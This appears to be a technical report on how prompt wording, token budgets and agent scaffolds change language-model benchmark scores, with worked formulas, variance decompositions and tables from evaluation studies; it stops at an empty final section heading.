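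Work from 2023 and 2024 showed how large these effects were at the time. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Sclar and colleagues found that open models could be highly sensitive to formatting changes that didn't affect meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Mizrahi and colleagues of 20 models and 39 tasks, in which rewording the instructions changed the models' scores and ranking. Larger models were also affected. In the Llama 2 chat family, the standard deviation across prompts was 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter model, although the larger model's average score was higher.

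Prompt format can still affect scores. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between solved examples shifted accuracy by up to 30 points. Afridi and colleagues list prompt sensitivity among the limitations that persisted from GPT-3 to GPT-5. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive than their base versions. On the science test ARC, the first solved example reduced most models' sensitivity more than any later one. One example is enough to show what kind of answer the evaluator wants, so part of the sensitivity probably comes from prompts that leave the task unclear.

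### Separating a better prompt from a lucky one

An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the best result will usually report too high a score. Suppose all 20 prompts are equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%, and the benchmark has 200 questions. Each measured score then has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 6 points above the average by luck alone. The real gap is smaller, though still above zero, because all the prompts use the same questions.

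The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its advantage on another:

$$T = S_{\text{new}}(p^*) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} S_{\text{new}}(p_i)$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the prompts, $p^*$ is the one that did best on the first set, and $S_{\text{new}}$ is the score on the second. Suppose $p^*$ scores 78% on the first set and 74% on the second, while the average prompt scores 70% on both. The tuned part $T$ is then 74 − 70 = 4 points. The other 4 points of its first-set lead were luck, or a fit to those particular questions.

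The average and spread of scores across prompts are worth reporting too. *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, gives each model's mean accuracy and standard deviation over many prompts. It also notes that a large spread isn't always a fault, because a model that follows instructions well should behave differently when the instructions differ. The prompts in such a comparison should therefore all ask for the same thing.

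Running the same prompts on a second model measures transfer. If the chosen prompt added 4 points on the old model and adds 1 on the new one, the carry-over ratio is 0.25. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* cites a 2022 finding that the best order of examples for one model was often not the best for another. Automatic prompt optimizers can try far more candidates than a person can, so they have more chances to fit the quirks of one model and one set of questions. A forecaster shouldn't assume that an optimized prompt's gain will carry over until someone has tested it on new questions and on a second model.

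### "Think step by step" on reasoning models

The best-known prompting technique is chain of thought, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering. *To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. The technique helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

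Reasoning models already think step by step without being asked. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that telling them to do so brought only marginal benefits and made them take 20% to 80% longer. *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026) gives the gains from that report as 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini. Models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites tests on tasks from cognitive psychology in which the instruction significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models.

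Other wording may also matter less. In *ReasonIF* (2025), rewording the prompt did not significantly change how well three reasoning models followed instructions while reasoning. This is only indirect evidence about benchmark scores, since the test didn't measure accuracy.

A prompt can still help by changing how many tokens the model uses. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* describes asking ChatGPT-5 to count the references in a document. It gave the wrong number after thinking for under 5 seconds in one conversation, and the correct number after about 400 seconds in another. The report found that telling a model to "think hard" gave more consistent results than leaving the amount of thinking up to the model. An evaluator who compares such prompts without counting tokens would attribute a gain from extra tokens to the wording.

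More thinking isn't always the best use of tokens, however. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) prompted reasoning models to skip their long deliberation and make several attempts instead. At similar token budgets, this usually raised the chance that at least one attempt was correct. That helps only if someone can tell which attempt is correct.

### Score as a curve over the budget

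Since a score depends on the budget, the natural way to report it is as a curve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew such curves at AISI for six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. They used the same scaffold throughout and ran each task ten times per model. The height of the curve at $t$ tokens is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

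where $N$ is the number of attempts, $s_i$ is the credit that attempt $i$ eventually earned, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it had used when it first earned that credit. One long run thus gives the score at every smaller budget too.

The researchers compared the largest budget they allowed with the largest one that evaluators usually allow. The last column divides their average gain by the number of times the budget doubled:

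| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

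McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the software benchmarks TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro show little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets, but this holds only for SWE-Bench Pro. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points because its budget grew by little more than a third. Per doubling of the budget, it gained nearly as much as FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at its limit. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from just 12 problems.

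Some of these gains depend on generous scoring. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and it got credit if any of them was right. In half the runs, it was also told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extended budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Users rarely have this feedback, and they can't pick the right answer from a long list unless they have a way to check it. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct solution kept it.

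### Equal budgets and best budgets

A comparison at equal budgets removes the effect of giving the newer model more tokens. AISI made such a comparison using a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. The 8.1-step difference is progress in the model. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%. If Opus 4.6 gained that much, it would complete about 15.6 steps, and comparing that result with GPT-4o's at 10 million tokens would combine 8.1 steps of model progress with 5.8 steps from the larger budget.

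But a single equal budget can also hide progress. AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where newer models have the most to gain. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably complete cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 2 hours, compared with about 14 hours at 50 million tokens.

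It also helps to compare models at their best budgets, where each model's score stops rising. If a score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound. In McFadyen and colleagues' task-by-task analysis, newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks it covered, but they needed fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Much of their progress was in solving tasks that older models couldn't solve even with plenty of tokens.

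Prices per token differ between models, so a plot of score against money spent is more useful to a buyer than one of score against tokens. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked at how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (The article puts the ratio at 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but its token counts imply 14.) The model trained with less compute is therefore cheaper to use for that score if its tokens cost less than about a fourteenth as much.

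### When a bought gain lasts

A gain bought with extra tokens can last if prices fall. Estimates of how fast they fall vary enormously. Ruiloba Portilla calculated that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 per year. A weighted average of the same data gave a factor of 32,000, or 27 without the one score threshold that the expensive o1 model distorted. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues estimated that better algorithms contributed a factor of about 10 per year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an earlier estimate from Gundlach's group of about 3 per year, adjusted for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

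A result that costs ten times what customers will pay becomes affordable in about six months if costs fall 73-fold a year, in a year if they fall 10-fold, and in a little over two years if they fall 3-fold. In each case the performance lasts, and the forecaster only has to estimate when it will reach ordinary users.

The rate of improvement may not last. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. Scores can therefore rise steadily because budgets double every few months, and the rise will slow when spending stops growing that fast, unless falling prices make up the difference. The price estimates measure the cost of reaching a fixed score, which falls partly because newer models need fewer or cheaper tokens. A forecaster who counts the full fall in cost and then adds a separate gain for better models counts the same progress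 twice. And if a cheap new model reaches the score because it was trained on that type of test, the fall in cost may not extend to other work.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing techniques across benchmarks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting every improvement into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is

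$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

where $C$ is the training compute of the model that uses the technique, and $C'$ is the compute that a model without the technique would need to match its score. Google's PaLM models provide an example. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter one did. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so their compute was proportional to their size, and the gain was about 540/62, or 9.

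Davidson and colleagues worked out such figures from published results for prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods. Most were above 5 and many above 20, although a technique with a large gain on one benchmark often had little or none on another. The figure for showing a model solved examples was more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, and about 2 on two other tests. Adding the techniques took little compute, with fine-tuning usually taking less than 1% of the original training compute. But some techniques greatly increased the compute needed for each answer, such as chain of thought, which used up to ten times as many tokens.

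Estimated gains depend heavily on the choice of models and tests. Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from chain of thought with a different family of models on eight datasets, few of them mathematical. The gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the datasets. The eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. A figure of 9 for GSM8K therefore can't be generalized to what chain of thought does for models overall.

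Large values can also arise for the wrong reason. When no larger model happens to match the improved score, the researchers assume that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If $R$ times the compute adds $h$ points and the technique adds $g$ points, then

$$\text{CEG} = R^{\,g/h}$$

One method of checking solutions to mathematics problems added 8 points, while 200 times the compute added 20, so the method's compute-equivalent gain was $200^{8/20}$, or about 8. If the extra compute had added only 5 points, the same 8-point improvement would have given a gain of about 4,800. A huge compute-equivalent gain may just mean that more training compute barely helps on that benchmark.

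Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the compute-equivalent gain from training models to reason at length. The central estimate was about 10 on three mathematics and science benchmarks, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended thinking mode and attributed roughly half the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so splitting a gain of 10 evenly gives a factor of about 3.2 for each. The share due to training is probably smaller, since even without extended thinking the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Reasoning also helped more widely than most earlier techniques, and only about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

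### How little training brings out an ability

When a prompt or some brief training raises a score, the model may have learned something new, or it may have had the ability all along. Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, looked for the smallest amount of training that makes the difference. They compared a pretrained model with a fully fine-tuned version, then trained copies in which only a few randomly chosen parameters could change. The share of the gap that $n$ parameters recover is

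$$R(n) = \frac{S_n - S_0}{S_{\text{full}} - S_0}$$

where $S_0$ is the pretrained model's score, $S_n$ the score after training $n$ parameters, and $S_{\text{full}}$ the score after full fine-tuning. Between 10 and 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across model sizes and families, including reasoning models.

So few parameters can't hold much new knowledge. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters store at most 1,600 bits, while the letters in MMLU's answer key alone take about 28,000. Closing half the gap must therefore have relied largely on what the model could already do. The 95% figure is weaker evidence, because 10,000 parameters can store 160,000 bits, enough to hold some new knowledge.

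*Bits That Count* (2026) measures the information a model takes from its training examples and can use on new ones. When training only brings out an existing ability, a few bits from a single example can unlock much of the model's best performance. This fits the large jump Wang and Heckel saw in a Llama model after brief practice.

The amount of training a gain requires gives forecasters a clue to what will happen next. A gain that takes almost no training is real for anyone who uses the model, but it is limited by what the model already knows.

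### Techniques that later models absorb

Developers often train a successful prompting technique into their next models. Chain of thought is the clearest example. In 2022, users had to write worked examples of the reasoning for each new kind of problem. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers then found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" gave much of the benefit, and developers later fine-tuned models to reason this way. Davidson and colleagues describe one early method, in which a model was trained on reasoning it had written. Users of models such as GPT-5.4 now choose how much reasoning effort they want.

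Invented scores show what absorption does to a comparison:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 60% |
| New model | 75% | 76% |

The prompt's effect has dropped from 20 points to 1, a carry-over ratio of 0.05, but the new model does better without the prompt than the old one did with it. A forecaster should therefore expect the new model to score about 76% with the prompt, not 95%. The new model scores 35 points higher than the old one when neither uses the prompt, but people who already used the prompt gained only 16 points.

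A low carry-over ratio alone doesn't prove absorption. The prompt might have relied on a quirk of the old model, in which case the new model without the prompt could score below the old model with it. Scores near 100% also leave little room for a prompt to improve them.

In August 2025, Epoch AI noted that many systems of cooperating models relied on "fancy prompts", and it similarly predicted that developers would train future models to work together instead.

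Developers can build general advice on how to reason into their models, because it is the same for every user. A prompt that supplies facts about a particular task, such as the date format that a company's database accepts, will keep helping however good the models become, because developers can't build those facts in.

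## The software around the model

An agent working on a long task may call its model hundreds of times. Between calls, software called the scaffold runs the commands the model generated, shortens the record of earlier steps and builds the next prompt. The scaffold, like a prompt or a token limit, can change while the model stays the same. Estimates of its effect range from almost nothing to more than that of the model itself.

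### One step of an agent's run

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe a scaffold $h$ as three procedures. At step $t$, two of them run on either side of the model:

$$s_t \;\xrightarrow{\;C_h\;}\; c_t \;\xrightarrow{\;\text{model } m\;}\; a_t \;\xrightarrow{\;U_h\;}\; (o_t,\, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the whole record so far, including the history, the files and the remaining budget. $C_h$ builds the text $c_t$ that the model $m$ sees. The model responds with an action $a_t$, such as a command to open a patient's file. $U_h$ carries out that action, collects the result $o_t$ and updates the record to $s_{t+1}$. The loop repeats until $T_h$ ends the run.

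An agent can lose points at any of these stages. Wang and colleagues built a simple scaffold whose features they could turn off one at a time, and tested it on 107 medical tasks, some of which involve using hospital and insurance websites in a browser. Without summaries of earlier steps, a small Qwen model's history outgrew the input limit in 67 of 72 browser runs, and the model's success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. The researchers had set the limit low so that summaries would matter. Ordinary scaffolds with the full limit summarized in only 2% to 5% of runs.

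Turning off the running plan cut the median run of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 176.5 turns to 63 on browser tasks and lowered its success rate by 18 points. The Qwen model's success rate didn't clearly change. When the tools were hidden behind a search function, Qwen found the right tool but then called it by name, which this scaffold doesn't allow. That happened in 95 of 96 runs on calculation tasks and tripled the number of tokens without changing the score. Removing tools can also help. Zhang and colleagues cite Vercel, a software company whose agent went from 80% to 100% on its tasks after the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2.

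Scaffolds also differ in how often the agent submits an answer. Wang and colleagues compared five released scaffolds on calculation and record-search tasks and found that answer rates for the same model differed by up to 54 points. On questions that the model answered in every scaffold, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. One scaffold has an optional reminder for agents that haven't written an answer file, and turning it on raised a model's score on record searches from 42% to 51%. This gain didn't come from added medical knowledge, but a hospital using the model with the reminder would benefit from it too.

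In extreme cases, the scaffold completes almost the entire task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a data-collection benchmark whose scaffold retried failed requests, paged through the results, removed duplicates and submitted the records. A script with no language model scored 96.8 and the leading models scored 97.5, so the benchmark could hardly have measured any progress in models. When the researchers left decisions about these steps to the models and graded the records against the correct ones, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1.

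### Every model in every scaffold

A crossed design separates the model's effect from the scaffold's by running every model in every scaffold. Wang and colleagues did so with five open models and five scaffolds, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. They split each average score into parts:

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

The score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ on repetition $\sigma$ is the overall average $\mu$ plus four terms. The term $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's own average lies above or below $\mu$, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the scaffold. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the difference between the pair's average score and $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h$, which can arise, for example, when a scaffold suits one model unusually well. The last term, $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$, is variation between repeated runs.

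Squaring each part and adding it up over all the scores gives

$$SS_M = HS\sum_m \alpha_m^2, \quad SS_H = MS\sum_h \beta_h^2, \quad SS_{MH} = S\sum_{m,h}\gamma_{mh}^2, \quad SS_E = \sum_{m,h,\sigma}\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}^2$$

for $M$ models, $H$ scaffolds and $S$ repetitions. Because no combination is missing, the four sums add up to the total variation, and each one divided by the total is that part's share.

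| Type of task | Model (%) | Scaffold (%) | Interaction (%) | Repeated runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Finding facts in long records | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| Browser tasks | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Average | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

The scaffold and its interaction with the model account for about a quarter of the variation on average. No scaffold was best in every case. The leading scaffold was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task type, and both times it was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

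The same sums show whether scores vary more when only the scaffold changes or when only the model does. With $N$ scores in total, the average variances are

$$\overline{HV} = \frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{N}, \qquad \overline{MV} = \frac{SS_M + SS_{MH}}{N}$$

For long records, $\overline{HV}$ divided by $\overline{MV}$ was 0.64 with all five models, so the model mattered more. With only the three models in the paper's main comparison, the ratio was 1.45. All of these shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers included.

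### Results that seem to conflict

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between leading models. In a public ranking on SWE-bench Pro, the top six models were within 4.9 points of each other when all used the SEAL scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nearly twice as much, 9.5 points, when run in Claude Code instead. Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models with each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and found that $\overline{HV}$ was 7.8 times $\overline{MV}$.

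Gundlach and colleagues analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in more than one scaffold and records both accuracy and cost. The choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in price-performance (the score a system reaches for its cost) than the choice of model did.

Other tests suggest that scaffolds matter little. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then ran three open models in three scaffolds on the remaining 642. They attributed 0.3% of the variance in outcomes to the scaffold and 2.7% to the model. In February 2026, METR found no significant gain from Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex over its own scaffolds.

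### Single attempts and average scores

Most of the gap between this 0.3% and the 12.4% from the medical tasks comes from the unit of analysis. Dan and colleagues analyzed single attempts, each of which either solved its task or failed, and such outcomes vary a lot whatever the scaffold.

Suppose one scaffold solves 50% of tasks and another solves 60%. If each attempt is scored 0 or 1, the pooled scores have a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The difference between the scaffolds contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, so even a ten-point gain explains only about 1% of the variance in single attempts.

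In SWE-Bench Pro V2, differences between tasks made up 31.7% of the variance, and 65.0% was left over as variation between attempts. Wang and colleagues had averaged over tasks before they calculated their shares, which removes the differences between tasks and most of the noise. The experiments are easier to compare if the model, scaffold and interaction parts are rescaled to add up to 100%:

| Experiment | Model (%) | Scaffold (%) | Interaction (%) |
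|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 80 | 9 | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 88 | 9 |

The medical tasks and SWE-Bench Pro V2 now agree fairly well. The real outlier is the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

### The choice of models and scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, which kept the model's share small. They also used very different scaffolds. The weakest didn't retry failed tool calls or compress the history, while the strongest checked every step and could return to an earlier state. Scores rose by 8.5 to 13 points from the weakest scaffold to the strongest. The researchers don't claim that their ratio of 7.8 holds elsewhere. It applies to someone choosing between similar models and still running a bare scaffold. They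 also count six cases where two models swap places between scaffolds, but in each case the lead was 2.5 points or less in at least one scaffold, so some may be noise.

The scaffolds in SWE-Bench Pro V2 were all working products, and two of the three models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a scaffold to add points. Kimi K3 scored 96.0% in its worst scaffold and 97.7% in its best, a gain of 1.7 points. The weaker model Inkling scored 84.1% and 91.6%, a gain of 7.5 points. But the better scaffold removed more than 40% of the errors for both models, and the gains are closer on the logit scale, at 0.57 and 0.72.

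*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, and found larger differences. At the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between scaffolds. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the others, so the gap isn't due only to how the scaffolds organize the work.

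### Scores at a given price

Gundlach and colleagues converted scores to logits and predicted them from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price, which together explained about 52% of the variation. Adding a separate term for each scaffold explained more of the remaining variation than adding one for each model.

Controlling for price reduces the gain credited to the model. If a large model scores ten points more than a small one, and its higher price already predicts nine of them, the model term can add only one. Scaffolds, by contrast, can greatly change the cost. In the strongest cases, moving from a general scaffold to a specialized one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. At the tenfold yearly fall in prices that Gundlach's group had estimated, that saving equals about two years of progress. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the scaffold also affected cost more than accuracy.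 Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, with scores only 1.5 points apart.

The leaderboard's structure also favors scaffolds in this comparison. Most scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, so their terms can fit that benchmark closely, while each model gets one term for all the benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same leaderboard without controlling for price, and put the probability that models vary more than scaffolds in their overall effect at about 50%.

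Hardy and colleagues also calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks its entries, on a scale from 0 to 1. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. For the models alone, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. More tasks would barely help, because with unlimited tasks the reliability of a model ranking only approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

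where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance of the interaction and $n_a$ the number of scaffolds. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, unlimited tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to 0.153. To find out which model is better, an evaluator would do more good by adding a scaffold.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

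METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It normally uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct takes an action, shows the model the result and repeats. Triframe has the model propose and rate several actions at each step, then carries out only the highest-rated one.

Critics say this setup misses real gains, because much of the improvement programmers noticed during 2025 came with Claude Code and Codex. METR responds that it has tested both tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of randomly resampled results, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Preliminary results suggested that each model was already using the better of METR's two scaffolds, so the baseline was strong.

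METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. METR suggests instead that these tools are designed for a person to check in on the work, whereas its tasks run without one. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR acknowledges that its versions of the tools had some flaws, and that the specialized model GPT-5-Codex might use Codex better than GPT-5 does.

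The test is good evidence that METR wasn't greatly underestimating what these two models could do alone. It can't measure how much the tools help a programmer who steers them, so the critics may still be right about everyday use. It also doesn't contradict the 9.5 points that the same Opus 4.5 gained on SWE-bench Pro, because that gain was measured against SEAL on other tasks and comes from a public ranking rather than a controlled experiment.

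### General tools and rules for one benchmark

Whether a gain from a scaffold carries over to other tasks depends largely on what the scaffold adds. A file editor is useful on any task with files, while code that recognizes a particular benchmark and applies rules for its questions is useful only on that benchmark.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for the weaker GPT-5.4-mini. The strong models could practice on 195 sample questions. On four benchmarks about what characters know and believe, GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% without a scaffold, an average of 76% with one, and 91% with the best one. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold.

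Almost all the scaffolds (95%) sorted questions by benchmark and handled each type differently. Just over half contained code that worked out some answers by fixed rules. On the benchmark BigToM, the answer often follows from whether a character saw something change, and the best scaffolds scored 100%. The gains carried over to other questions from the same four benchmarks, where final scores were only about two points lower than on the sample questions. But the researchers didn't test the scaffolds on a fifth benchmark, and there is no reason to expect a rule written for BigToM to help there. More general features, such as checking that the answer is in the right format, probably would.

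A specialized scaffold can also hide differences between models. Without one, Gemini 3.5 Flash led GPT-5.4-mini by 27 points on these benchmarks. With a human-designed scaffold for such questions, the models scored 94.1% and 93.9%.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, tested what happens on a different benchmark. They used an automatic method called Meta-Harness to improve a simple scaffold on 100 programming tasks, then ran the result on DeepSWE. The score fell from 73.2% to 69.0%. The new scaffold gained 12.7 points from attempts that had failed before, but lost 16.8 on attempts that had succeeded. The net change is

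$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,r - p_0\,q$$

where $p_0$ is the original success rate, $r$ the share of failures that the scaffold fixes and $q$ the share of successes that it breaks. At a success rate of 50%, a scaffold helps as long as $r$ is larger than $q$. At 73%, $q$ has to be below about 0.37 times $r$, and at 90% below 0.11 times $r$. Extra rules therefore become riskier as models improve.

Xia and colleagues' own method keeps only rules that don't depend on the solution to a particular task, such as checking the requirements again after the tests pass. It raised the DeepSWE score by 3.2 points when it learned from all 100 tasks, but lowered the score when it learned from 25 or 50. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so each difference amounts to about three or four tasks. Results for other automatic methods are also mixed. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes weak or negative carry-over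 to new tasks for a method called GEPA, while *MemoHarness* (2026) reports inconsistent gains on outside benchmarks.

### More reliable or newly able

A scaffold can help a model succeed more often on tasks it already solves sometimes, or it can bring new tasks within reach. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by giving models many attempts. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, a tuned scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on a single attempt by 25 points, but raised the share of cases solved at least once in 64 attempts by only 3 points. Most of the gain was in reliability, which matters to users but is limited by what the model can already do. The tuned scaffold put the smaller model 16 points ahead of GPT-OSS-120B on one attempt, but 4 points behind on 64.

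Scaffolds can do more when the agent has to look for information. On one question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The tuned scaffold searched for a name from the first search's results, and the model answered correctly 122 times. This technique would be useful in many other searches. But on the hardest questions in that benchmark, the tuned scaffolds raised the share solved with 128 attempts by at most 2.4 points over the original.

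### Carrying a scaffold over to another model

Some scaffolds help models they were not designed for. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tuned a scaffold with GPT-5.4 and then gave it unchanged to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score rose from 70.2% to 73.6% on tasks left out of the tuning. *AutoSaddler* (2026) ran a similar test, using scaffolds developed with Claude Opus 4.6 on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper's own method added 5.6 points, while scaffolds from GEPA and Meta-Harness added 1.4 and 0.2, both within the noise.

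A stronger model may gain less from a scaffold. When five of the models in Qian and colleagues' experiment also wrote scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, its average score rose by 11 points, compared with 26 for GPT-5.4-mini. The carry-over ratio is 0.42 in points and 0.66 in logits, so part of the difference arises because Gemini had less room to improve. Gemini also lost 4 points on one benchmark and 2 on another, where it had already done well without help. As with prompts, developers may have trained the newer model to do some of what the scaffold adds.

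Scaffold gains don't always shrink as models improve. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Instead, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds at the harder level. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. Forecasters therefore need a measurement of the scaffold gain on the new model, because they can't safely assume that last year's gain will stay the same or fade.

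### Models trained inside their own scaffold

Developers can also train a model and its scaffold together. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude's behavior. Outside developers would find this hard to copy. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, but the researchers say they can't tell from their data whether joint training was the reason.

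If joint training gave a large general advantage, models should do better in their developers' scaffolds than in simple ones. Xia and colleagues compared the two for three models:

| Model | DeepSWE, simple scaffold (%) | DeepSWE, developer's scaffold (%) | Terminal-Bench, simple scaffold (%) | Terminal-Bench, developer's scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 65.5 | 55.8 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
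| GLM-5.3 Flash | 63.4 | 60.2 | 77.5 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.2 | 70.8 | 84.3 | 89.9 |

All three models did worse in their own developers' scaffolds on DeepSWE and better in them on Terminal-Bench. In the medical experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored higher in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex on every type of task. That suggests some scaffolds are better suited to the work, whichever company made the model. These results don't rule out an advantage from joint training, since neither paper establishes which models had trained in which scaffolds.

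Evaluators could look for such an advantage by running an old and a new model in both the developer's scaffold and a neutral one. Suppose the new model scores 12 points higher than the old one in the developer's scaffold but only 5 points higher in the neutral one. People who use the developer's product get the full 12-point gain, but 5 points is the better estimate for someone who plans to put the model into other software.

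## Chance, selection and faulty grading

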